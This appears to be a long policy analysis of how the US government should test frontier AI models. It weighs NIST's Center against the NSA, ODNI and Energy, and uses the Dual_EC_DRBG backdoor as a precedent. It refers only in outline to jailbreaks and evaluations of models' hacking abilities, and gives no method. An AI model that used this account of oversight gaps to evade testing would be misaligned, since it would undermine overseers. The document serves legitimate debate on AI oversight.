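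The claim that the tests had little influence is plausible, but it rests mainly on Transformer's reporting. Anthropic's statement confirms that government testing took place, and Amazon's role suggests that a private company's finding, rather than a government test, led to the order. But no public document shows what the Center found or what it told Lutnick, so its staff might have confirmed the jailbreak and supported the order. Earlier tests also shouldn't settle the matter once somebody finds a new weakness, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this weakness look minor.

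The Center could have settled much of the argument fairly quickly by giving the same codebase to Fable with the jailbreak and to GPT-5.5 without one, then counting the flaws each found. If GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 12 flaws that Fable found, the jailbreak added little. If Fable instead found 40, several of them serious, the order would look much more reasonable. The Center may have run this test, but the government has published no such comparison.

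The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide, but Mythos returned only to US organizations. According to DW, Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Another developer cannot tell from this whether its own model might face the same order.

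The five senators asked for the missing criteria, including how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked how a company can appeal, which agencies evaluate models, and which officials decide. They asked these questions two months after the executive order that was meant to organize the process.

### What would protect the findings

A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits the reasons for removal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. If the law had allowed Burns to be removed only for misconduct or neglect, the White House would have struggled to justify removing him after four days. That rule would not have kept Fall from resigning, though, and a director with a secure job could still have received the June order to stop publishing.

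A publication law would have dealt with that order more directly. Congress could require the Center to publish each assessment within 30 days unless a named official signs an exception and sends it to Congress. H.R. 9363, the House bill on the Center, has its own publication clause. The Center published its GLM-5.2 results nine days after it finished testing, so 30 days should usually be enough. Officials could still have withheld reports in June, but they would have had to give their names and reasons.

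American developers supply unreleased models voluntarily and in confidence, and some might stop if every result became public. Congress could require full reports on models that are already public. For confidential tests, it could require only a yearly count of models tested, serious problems found and problems fixed.

Scientific review before release would guard against altered findings. Outside experts would check the methods and conclusions and record any later changes, so an official who wanted a softer conclusion would have to overrule them in writing. Review would not have prevented the June halt, because reviewers don't decide whether a report is published. A slow review could also give officials an excuse to delay publication.

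An inspector general, who investigates a department from within and can demand its records, could have established who ordered the halt and whether anyone forced Fall out, but the answer would probably have come months later. Commerce's inspector general would also lose much of this power over the Center if its senior staff moved to the White House, since neither ONCD nor OSTP has an inspector general. Inspectors general are not secure in their own positions either. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes mass firings and canceled reports.

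A classified annex with a public summary best fits the administration's reason for secrecy, because it hides the dangerous details and releases the rest. The senators asked for their reply in this form. In June, Commerce could have published a paragraph on how serious the flaws in the Fable demonstration were and whether other public models could find them, and kept the jailbreak itself in the annex. The framework could probably be split the same way, although ONCD maintains that it can't reasonably separate any of it for release. But officials with something to hide would also write the summary. Cleared staff on a congressional committee could compare the two versions and object publicly if the summary was misleading.

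These safeguards protect the findings but don't oblige anyone to act on them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but Congress requires the transportation secretary to answer them in writing within 90 days. Congress could likewise require the Commerce secretary to obtain the Center's written assessment before restricting a model, or within ten days afterward in an emergency. The secretary would also have to respond to the assessment. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have restricted Fable against the Center's advice, but he would have had to explain why.

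## What NIST and the NSA's shared work on cryptography shows

NIST and the NSA have also shared responsibility for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, for almost four decades. NIST writes the standards for most of the government with advice from the NSA, and the NSA sets the rules for the most secret systems. Together they have produced standards used worldwide, but one of their standards probably contained an NSA backdoor.

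Commentators on AI testing do not seem to have drawn this comparison. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the security researcher Soghoian (2026), comes closest. It argues that NIST rather than the NSA should speak for the government, but about flaws in encryption, not tests of AI models.

### The 1987 act and the 1989 memorandum

In 1984 a directive from President Reagan put the NSA's director in charge of securing all US government information systems. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the privacy group EPIC's page on the law that followed, quotes an aide to a later NSA director as writing that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

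Congress reversed this with the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988). It made NIST responsible for standards to protect sensitive but unclassified information on federal computers, with technical advice from the NSA where appropriate. The Commerce secretary could make the standards compulsory for federal agencies. The president could overrule the secretary but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees.

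Just over a year later, the NSA's director and NIST's acting director signed a memorandum on how the agencies would work together, as The Christian Science Monitor's *COMMERCE DEPARTMENT TO PROTECT SENSITIVE INFORMATION* (1989) reported. They set up a working group of three members from each agency to review NIST's planned security techniques before NIST made them public. If the group couldn't settle a dispute within 60 days, either agency could take it to the secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and the dispute could then go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime.

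Socolar (1989), an official of the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), told Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that this arrangement seemed to give the NSA more than an advisory role. The NSA could hold up a NIST project simply by disagreeing with it, and the president could block a standard before NIST issued it, without the notice to Congress that the act required. NIST replied that the group would review only proposed research, but Socolar thought the NSA could still cause long delays.

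Socolar also objected that NIST had agreed to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without evaluating the systems again. The Center would be in much the same position if it had to rely on a classified test result without seeing how the NSA produced it.

The memorandum did not legally bind the Commerce secretary, and Socolar thought the agencies' behavior would matter more than the wording. The NSA remained influential. In 1991 NIST proposed a federal standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a file, and the NSA had designed the method it used. Cryptographers criticized the method's short keys, but nobody has found a backdoor in it.

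### Who sets the rules today

Congress has since replaced the 1987 act but kept its division of work. NIST sets standards for civilian agencies, and the NSA sets requirements for "national security systems", which handle classified information or serve military and intelligence purposes.

The two agencies have separate rules but use many of the same algorithms. Both are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing its older standards. The NSA has its own list of approved algorithms, which new purchases for national security systems must follow from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). But NIST standardized the list's main post-quantum algorithms through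 a public process.

The equivalent for AI would be for NIST to publish one testing method, which the Center and the NSA would each use with their own tasks and thresholds.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. A random number generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and keeps producing new numbers from it. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

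In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, which NIST printed without explaining where $Q$ came from. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number gives another point on the curve. If the generator's current state is the number $s$, it produces its output from $sQ$ and its next state from $sP$.

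Suppose somebody knows a secret number $e$ for which $P = eQ$. That person can multiply the output point by $e$:

$$e(sQ)=s(eQ)=sP.$$

The result gives the generator's next state, and with it every later output.

Ordinary powers and remainders can illustrate the trick. Suppose $Q$ is 5, $P$ is 10, and the generator keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The secret number is 3, because $5^3$ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, the value of $P$. If the state is 7, the generator outputs the remainder of $5^7$, which is 17, and moves to the remainder of $10^7$, which is 14. An attacker who knows the secret number and sees the output 17 can calculate $17^3$, which is 4,913 and also leaves a remainder of 14. The attacker now knows the new state and can calculate the next output, 13.

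Anyone could find the 3 by trial and error. With the real points, nobody knows a practical way to calculate $e$ using an ordinary computer, but whoever chose $Q$ could have picked $e$ first. The real generator also dropped 16 bits of each output, so an attacker had to try up to $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this weakness at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing the secret number. They had found the problem using only the published standard, within 14 months of its publication.

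NIST nevertheless kept the generator in its standard for more than six years after their talk. It had also received an earlier warning. In a 2014 presentation, NIST's John Kelsey showed emails from 2004 in which he had asked where $Q$ came from. A contractor who had worked on the design replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating $Q$ and had not allowed the contractor to discuss this publicly.

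In September 2013 The New York Times reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed for its adoption, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the weakened generator its default, as Techdirt's *Security Researchers Find RSA Even More Completely Compromised By The NSA* (2014) recounted. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in April 2014 and issued the revised standard in 2015.

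Nobody has published the secret number or proved that the NSA had it. But the unexplained point, the refusal to discuss it and the payment together make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

### The 2014 review

NIST asked an outside advisory committee to examine how it developed its cryptographic standards. The committee brought in seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and Vint Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, and reported in July 2014. Several of the experts thought NIST had trusted the NSA too much.

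The committee recommended that NIST employ enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also wanted NIST to keep better records and explain its decisions, but it did not tell NIST to stop consulting the NSA.

NIST published a revised description of its process in 2016, committing to openness and transparency. Later that year it invited cryptographers to submit post-quantum algorithms for public examination. The designers published their methods, and other researchers tried to break them. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round before two researchers in Belgium broke a version of it in 2022, using about an hour of computing on a single processor core. NIST released its first three post-quantum standards in 2024.

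This seems a clear improvement on NIST's handling of Dual_EC_DRBG, although it did not end suspicion of the NSA. In 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of the NSA's involvement in the process. NIST's independence also depends on having enough staff. One official told CyberScoop that recent progress had come "in spite of the loss" of employees. The Center, with $10 million a year, would find it even harder to check the NSA's work across several kinds of dangerous ability.

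### The response to AI discoveries in December 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that its AI had found about lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. It had shown them to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), those cryptographers explained that the new attack needed a large quantum computer and, against NIST's standards, vastly more computation than known attacks. They expected the attack to improve and urged NIST to standardize algorithms based on other kinds of mathematics.

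On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. NIST published little of its reasoning, but any expert could compare its conclusion with Anthropic's papers and the outside assessment.

On December 2, NSA (2026) told owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Otto connected this warning with the lattice papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST's confidence in the new standards was therefore compatible with the NSA's concern about older methods.

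The companies withheld their methods, and neither they nor the government named the affected algorithms. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's technical advice that an ordinary computer might be able to attack some common elliptic-curve methods. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew a similar conclusion in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) and noted that the NSA still accepted RSA encryption with long enough keys.

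So the NSA, the more secretive agency, gave outsiders more technical clues than NIST did. Soghoian still wants NIST to speak for the government, partly because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. The NSA also breaks codes to collect intelligence, so it might have known about the weaknesses already and kept quiet, though there is no public evidence that it did.

The NSA may also want more control over this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies. The proposed rules would require security clearances and give the NSA a "first look" at findings, according to Soghoian. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause their work, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (December 8, 2026). A first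 look could still leave time for outside review, but the NSA could decide whether that review happened.

### How far the comparison applies to AI testing

The Dual_EC_DRBG case is good evidence for letting outsiders check the government's technical work. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because NIST had published the algorithm. Nobody without a clearance can examine the NSA's AI benchmark that way. But a hacking test loses much of its value once its tasks are public, whereas a sound encryption algorithm stays secure after publication because its security depends on a secret key.

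Checking a test score is also harder than checking a mathematical argument. Anyone can repeat the calculation with 5, 10 and 23 above. To confirm that a model solved 35% of a set of tasks, a reviewer needs the tasks, the same setup and often access to an unreleased model. Cleared reviewers could do this, but they would be far fewer than the cryptographers who read NIST's standards.

The NSA's conflict of interest is also different with AI models. The agency could use a weak encryption standard to read other people's messages, but a badly chosen threshold for AI models wouldn't give it that access. It might be more tempted to keep a test's findings secret. If a model found an unknown flaw in a foreign phone network, for example, the NSA might want to exploit the flaw instead of telling the manufacturer. The cryptography precedent is therefore a stronger reason to let another agency see the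 findings than to exclude the NSA from designing the test.

Dividing the work by type of computer system would also be difficult for AI. NIST and the NSA can set different encryption rules for a benefits office and a military network. But the same AI model could break into both, and its developer needs one answer about whether to release it.

Cryptographic standards also change slowly. NIST finished its first post-quantum standards about eight years after it called for algorithms. In September 2025 it was still planning the second revision of its random number standard, ten years after the revision that dropped Dual_EC_DRBG. By contrast, the Center judged GLM-5.2 to be only four months behind the closed models in hacking. NIST could take a few years to agree on how to report uncertainty, but an agency can't spend that long judging one model.

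A law like the 1987 act could give NIST a firmer role in AI testing, but Congress would also need to specify how the agencies settle disputes. Under the 1989 memorandum, either agency had to wait 60 days before taking a disagreement to the two secretaries. Under the August 2026 framework, the government has at most 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to trusted partners. With the same 60-day wait, those partners could have the model for a month before a dispute reached the secretaries.

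## The case for a NIST lead and the objections to it

The case for putting NIST in charge rests on five claims: NIST's expertise is measurement; companies share more with a body that can't penalize them; the Center already has staff, agreements and tests; no security agency covers every risk; and a civilian agency can publish its work. Different claims support giving NIST different jobs, and some would support another civilian agency just as well.

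### Measurement expertise

NIST provides nearly 600 calibration services and more than 1,100 reference materials, according to Szakal (2026) in *NIST Strategy Overview*. Agencies need similar help when they get different scores from the same AI model. NIST also has a formal role in getting agencies to agree. Its *Standards Update* (2026) lists NIST as the president's principal adviser on standards policy and the chair of the interagency committee on the subject.

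But an agency that is good at measurement may not know what to measure. To test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, a tester has to know how such attacks work, and experience in calibrating instruments doesn't provide that knowledge. Without it, an agency could produce a benchmark that has a tiny margin of error but consists entirely of tasks that are no use to a real attacker.

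Some of the Center's expertise also came from outside NIST. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer. If the expertise lies mainly in a few recruits, they could take it to another agency.

This objection is only partly right. The Center wrote AI 800-3 with another NIST laboratory, and separating the sources of uncertainty in a score is ordinary measurement science. NIST therefore has a strong claim to set the rules on attempts, scoring and margins of error, but a much weaker claim to choose the tasks in a hacking test or decide what score is too dangerous.

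Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took a similar position in July 2025. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that he told a technology industry audience the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics", meaning standards and measurement science. Industry could then run its own evaluations, and each sector could work out what a good evaluation looks like for its own uses.

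That division makes sense for a hospital's scheduling software, since the seller and the buyer both want it to work. It makes less sense for weapons and hacking, because the developer pays to test for dangerous abilities while most of the harm from missing one falls on other people. The developer may therefore not test thoroughly enough.

Kratsios probably didn't mean that the Center should stop testing. Just a day earlier, the AI Action Plan had given the Center the lead on national security evaluations. Kratsios co-wrote that plan, according to McKenzie's *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (2026). In January 2026 he still wanted the Center to focus on standards, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of a House hearing. By July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, his emphasis had changed, and he told Congress that the government needed to recruit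 talented people for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models", FedScoop reported.

### A body that cannot penalize companies

A developer that reports a flaw to a regulator may be handing over evidence for a fine, whereas one that reports it to the Center gets free expert advice. The government may also have to rely on developers' goodwill. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) found no law that clearly lets the president compel testing. They thought the Defense Production Act was the least unlikely candidate. It lets the government collect information from companies, but they read that power as a way to find weak points in supply chains and doubted that it covers handing over an AI model.

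They also thought companies had good reasons to volunteer for testing. A developer that skipped federal testing would look terrible if criminals then used its model in a wave of cyberattacks, and volunteering might keep Congress from making testing mandatory. They suggested giving the Center two or three weeks with each model before release.

At least five large developers have signed agreements with the Center, and developers frequently supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. That is good evidence that a body can get deep access without the power to impose penalties, but it doesn't show that a regulator would get less. Drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial data because they can't sell the drug otherwise. Voluntary access is also least reliable when a company expects a bad result.

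A more awkward objection is that the Center's parent department can penalize companies, as it did by imposing export controls on Anthropic. Even if the Center's results played no part in that decision, any developer's lawyers will now ask whether a confidential finding could reach the officials who impose such controls.

Congress could forbid Commerce to use the Center's findings in this way, but then the department might have to ignore a danger its own testers had found. A narrower rule could let the Center pass on only serious findings and require it to tell the developer when it does. Companies would still have some reason to hold back, though less than now.

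Leaks are another worry. Ball and Frazier wanted the Center to share its findings with CISA, which could help likely targets prepare. They warned that companies would stop cooperating unless CISA guarded the information carefully. The same applies to every agency in the TRAINS Taskforce, so companies may tell the Center less if it shares its findings more widely.

This claim supports making a non-regulator the main contact for developers, but it isn't an argument for NIST in particular. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, and it also gets leading American models before release.

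### The Center's head start

NIST was not the obvious choice at first. One reasonable argument in 2024 was that Energy, Homeland Security or a joint body could have taken the job, because testing whether models can help with weapons or hacking is national security work of a kind that Commerce rarely does. But the argument was also that the question had changed once President Biden gave NIST the task, and that people who cared about the work should help NIST do it well.

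NIST's position has become stronger since then. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, covering agent security, real-world applications, chemistry and biology, hacking, frontier models and partnerships. CAISI also has private benchmarks, and its staff have learned from their own mistakes.

Another agency could replace some of this fairly cheaply. The Center received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, plus a single award of $10 million, so the government has spent at most about $40 million on it. By the estimates below, one well-funded year would cost more than that. People and time would be harder to replace. Some staff would resign rather than move, and a new agency would have to negotiate its own agreements while developers kept releasing models.

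The head start may also have produced less than it should have. In July 2026 Transformer pointed out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the Center. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the Center reports to developers in confidence and they may have fixed problems without crediting it. But it is a reason to ask whether the Center has enough people.

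### Money and staff

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center in fiscal 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The other $10 million came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' technology. That money was to pay for evaluation tools, model testing and guidance for other agencies, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024).

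The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes the award as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. In May 2026, it therefore put the Center's funding at about $15 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so the extra money has probably run out. The $10 million a year that ABC News reported in November is likely the better figure now.

The British institute's budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and falls to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to the UK's science department, DSIT (2025). ABC News reported that the Center gets about one-eighth as much as the institute, while Transformer reported that the institute has almost six times the Center's funding. Both can be right. At about $1.33 to the pound, the ratio depends on which figure one uses for each country:

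| British budget | Against $10 million | Against $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (about $88 million) | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (about $80 million) | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

ABC News' figure matches the newer British budget and the Center's appropriation alone. Transformer's matches the older British budget and includes the loan.

UK AISI says it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so the gap in resources may be wider than the gap in budgets. But the Center can ask the Energy Department's laboratories for help, and they have some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

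NIST does not publish the Center's headcount, but Transformer put UK AISI's workforce at more than three times the Center's. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. At the end of September, none of the Center's six teams was hiring.

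NIST doesn't say how many of the staff have security clearances either. The number is probably small because the whole staff is small, and this limits what the Center can learn from the NSA or the weapons laboratories. Borrowing cleared specialists would help, but their home agencies could recall them in a crisis, when the Center would need them most.

Estimates of what the Center needs vary widely:

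| Source | Amount per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| House bill on the Center | $20 million | Roughly its current work, with some improvements |
| IFP, smaller version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards, with little work with industry or other countries |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones |
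| IFP, full version | $84 million | Everything the AI Action Plan asks of the Center on AI readiness |
| Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | Close to $100 million | The Center's expanded mission |

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a larger version of the Center in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The larger center would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up, and would have its own high-security computers.

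IFP also calculated that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the Center needs, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country with a government ten times as large. The $84 million estimate is more useful because IFP built it up from individual tasks, and it is close to what Britain spends.

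Funding alone might not get the Center the experts it needs. Kratsios told Congress in July that they could easily earn more at private companies. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the bill's funding from $20 million to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. According to Transformer, a House rule also capped what the bill could authorize.

The small budget is a serious objection to having the Center run most of the government's tests. It matters much less for writing testing methods, which takes fewer people and hardly any computing.

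### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the June order, proposes that Congress strengthen the Center and establish it permanently in law. Its director would answer to the Commerce secretary or another cabinet member rather than to NIST's director. The Center would get faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers, and security agencies would have to lend it people and data.

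Once the Center had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. The Center could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain what they had done about them. Mandatory testing would fix one of the Center's main weaknesses, which is that companies can refuse to be tested.

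OpenAI also wants a legal deadline, after which a developer could release its model even if the Center hadn't finished evaluating it. If the Center has a small staff, the deadline could defeat the purpose of evaluating models before release. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each test takes three weeks and the Center can test two models at a time. If six models arrive on the same day, the Center finishes only two by the deadline, and companies could release the other four without a completed evaluation. The Center would need three times the capacity to finish all six in time.

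OpenAI knows better than most what developers are willing to share, but it has an interest in a tester that can't stop its products. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spent a week in June asking lawmakers to fund testing and to reject any requirement for approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. OpenAI also wants the federal system to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that OpenAI's plan describes this override in much more detail than the measurement methods and thresholds the system would depend on. If Congress adopted the override first and funded the Center later, the public could lose the state rules before it had a working federal test.

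### Risks that no security agency covers

Uren's argument against an intelligence-run process also applies to NIST, because neither the NSA nor NIST's Center has all the expertise needed to be the sole tester. None of the Center's six teams specializes in nuclear weapons, and IFP expects the Center to develop weapons tests together with Energy or Homeland Security.

The argument works better for civilian uses of AI. Obernolte told Kratsios in January that the Center's evaluations give regulators of different industries a common "toolbox", so that each doesn't have to start from scratch. A banking regulator and a medical regulator could, for example, use the same test of agent hijacking. The NSA could develop such a test too, but it would be an odd agency to supply one to a regulator of hospital software, particularly if it couldn't explain how the test worked.

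Coordinating the agencies also requires authority that the Center lacks. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, although the government had set up a testing center more than two years earlier. OpenAI's plan would have the White House direct other agencies to help the Center, which implies that the Center can't get enough help by asking.

The range of risks is a reason to prefer a hub to separate programs. NIST is well suited to setting the hub's common methods, but it would need a presidential order or a law to collect the other agencies' results.

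### An unclassified home

A civilian agency can publish its methods, invite criticism from university researchers and work with foreign institutes whose staff have no US security clearances. Because the Center published its reports on Chinese models, outsiders could debate whether its comparisons were fair. Senator Budd wrote in June that the Center's joint research helps companies and independent groups monitor frontier AI themselves (Office of Senator Budd).

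Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*, made a stronger claim about OpenAI's plan. He called mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency "the way to ensure it does not become a licensing regime", in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. That was too optimistic, because Commerce is also a civilian department and it still imposed the June export controls. Unclassified testing makes it harder for officials to invent a reason for restricting a model, but it doesn't take away their other legal powers.

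Placing the Center in an unclassified agency allows it to publish reports but doesn't guarantee that it will, as the reported halt in June showed. Senators and journalists could complain about the halt because they had seen the earlier reports, which probably wouldn't have been published if the Center had always been part of the NSA.

Critics might also worry that a civilian tester would be cut off from secret intelligence, but Britain's experience suggests that this is avoidable. UK AISI belongs to a civilian science department, but its interim director used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and it works with Britain's cybersecurity agency. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings have a direct route to the top of the government. The Center has lacked such a route for most of its existence.

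### Commerce's interests and NIST's neutrality

Commerce's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity", which could conflict with warning the public about an American product. Transformer reports that this concern led some lawmakers to consider moving the Center to another department. But keeping the Center in NIST and removing it from the control of Commerce's political leaders wouldn't remove the conflict, because NIST's own mission is "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" (Szakal and Sunder, 2025, *NIST’s Alignment with Administration Priorities*).

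The DeepSeek V4 Pro report suggests that this conflict is unlikely to change a score on a benchmark that the staff chose in advance. It could more easily bias officials' decisions about which results to mention, how urgently to warn a company or where to set a threshold. The British institute has a similar conflict, since DSIT is also responsible for promoting growth through research and innovation, yet the institute still publishes unflattering results about leading models. But neither body approves releases. The conflict would be much more serious if the same officials had to promote sales and decide whether to stop them.

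Political pressure is a better-documented problem, but it is a weaker argument for moving the Center than it seems, because the president can also fire the heads of Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Obernolte wants to write the Center into law to keep each administration from replacing it with a new body. When he asked in January whether Congress should do this, Kratsios praised the Center but didn't answer directly.

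National security work could also harm the rest of NIST. A German laboratory that buys a NIST reference material has to trust that politics did not influence the figures on its certificate. Lutnick has used the Center's reports on Chinese models partly to advertise American AI, and the Dual_EC_DRBG affair had already damaged trust in NIST's cryptography. Kratsios told the House subcommittee that putting political rhetoric into NIST's work "devalues and corrupts" its broader efforts. He was referring to guidance written under Biden, but the criticism applies equally to Lutnick's boast that American AI "dominates".

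There is no clear public evidence that foreign laboratories or standards bodies trust NIST less because of the Center. Keeping the Center apart from NIST's other laboratories would reduce the risk of losing that trust, and NIST already runs its blind tests of AI models in a separate laboratory. But the more isolated the Center becomes, the less it benefits from NIST's experience in measurement, which was the best reason to put it there.

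### Which jobs the claims support

The case for NIST looks quite different for each of the four jobs that a lead agency might do:

| Claim | Contact with developers | Running tests | Setting methods | Advising or deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement is NIST's expertise | Little support | Supports scoring, but not the choice of tasks | Strong support | Supports advice on how reliable a result is |
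| The Center can't penalize companies | Strong support, though other non-regulators would qualify | Some support, because tests need access | Little support | Supports advice and counts against deciding |
| The Center has staff, agreements and tests | Strong support | Supports unclassified tests, within its budget | Some support | Supports technical advice |
| AI risks span many subjects | Some support for a single contact | Supports sharing the tests among agencies | Strong support for common methods | Supports combined advice, if agencies share results |
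| An unclassified home allows openness | Some support, especially for foreign developers | Supports unclassified tests | Strong support, because outsiders can criticize the methods | Supports advice that the public can read |

The case for a NIST lead is strongest for setting evaluation methods, where most of the objections hardly apply. Writing a rule on how to report uncertainty, for example, doesn't require a large budget, many staff with security clearances or the power to compel companies. The main risk is that the work would damage NIST's reputation for neutrality, and publishing the methods for comment would reduce that risk.

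The Center also has a good claim to be the developers' main contact, as long as companies believe that Commerce won't misuse what they share. It can lead unclassified tests, but not for every important model on $10 million a year. Classified tests need staff and information that other agencies have.

None of the five claims supports letting NIST decide whether to restrict a model. If the Center could block releases, companies would have the same reasons to be guarded with it as with any regulator, and it would lose much of what makes it a good contact. It can still tell the officials who make that decision what a model is capable of and how certain the result is.

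## The alternatives to a NIST lead

People who want someone other than NIST in charge are mostly reacting to the Center's small budget, poor access to classified information, and lack of protection from White House pressure. Most of the alternatives would fix one of these weaknesses and make another worse.

### A center under the Director of National Intelligence

In May 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) proposed a large evaluation center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Intelligence agencies would have tested frontier models before release. Anthropic's Mythos had just found more than 10,000 unknown software flaws, and national security officials argued that a civilian standards body was the wrong place to test such a model. ONCD has not published the proposal, so outsiders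 don't know what budget or powers the center would have had.

An intelligence center's staff would have security clearances from the start. If a model found an unusual way into a power company's network, the staff could check whether foreign hackers were already using it. ODNI mainly coordinates other agencies, so it would probably borrow hackers from the NSA and weapons scientists from the Energy Department. It would then be a hub with access to secret results, which the Center often can't see.

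ODNI was already preparing to do some testing. Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, reported that ODNI and the Defense Department were asking companies for software to run evaluations, along with a set of benchmarks that the government would define.

Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. The first objection looks doubtful, at least for American companies, since OpenAI, Google and others submitted models for the White House's security review. The second is stronger, because a foreign hospital has good reason to doubt an intelligence agency's assurance that a model is secure. The agency might prefer to keep quiet about a flaw and use it.

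An intelligence center would also publish less of its work. It could release an unclassified assessment of AI, as ODNI does every year for threats to the country, but outsiders would have to take its conclusions on trust because they couldn't see the tests.

The administration does not appear to have created the proposed center, though the security agencies got much of what they wanted. According to The Next Web, the draft order that Trump declined to sign on May 21 would have given the Center a formal mandate. The June 2 order gave the main role to the NSA instead. The government still has no known classified tester for biology and no one who sees every agency's results. A small ODNI office could fill both gaps without taking over the Center's work.

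Another reason for caution about an ODNI center is that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has also led White House discussions of technology and economic policy since October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The center's test results would reach a powerful official quickly, but the same official would oversee the testers and help set the policy that their results might reflect badly on.

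### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

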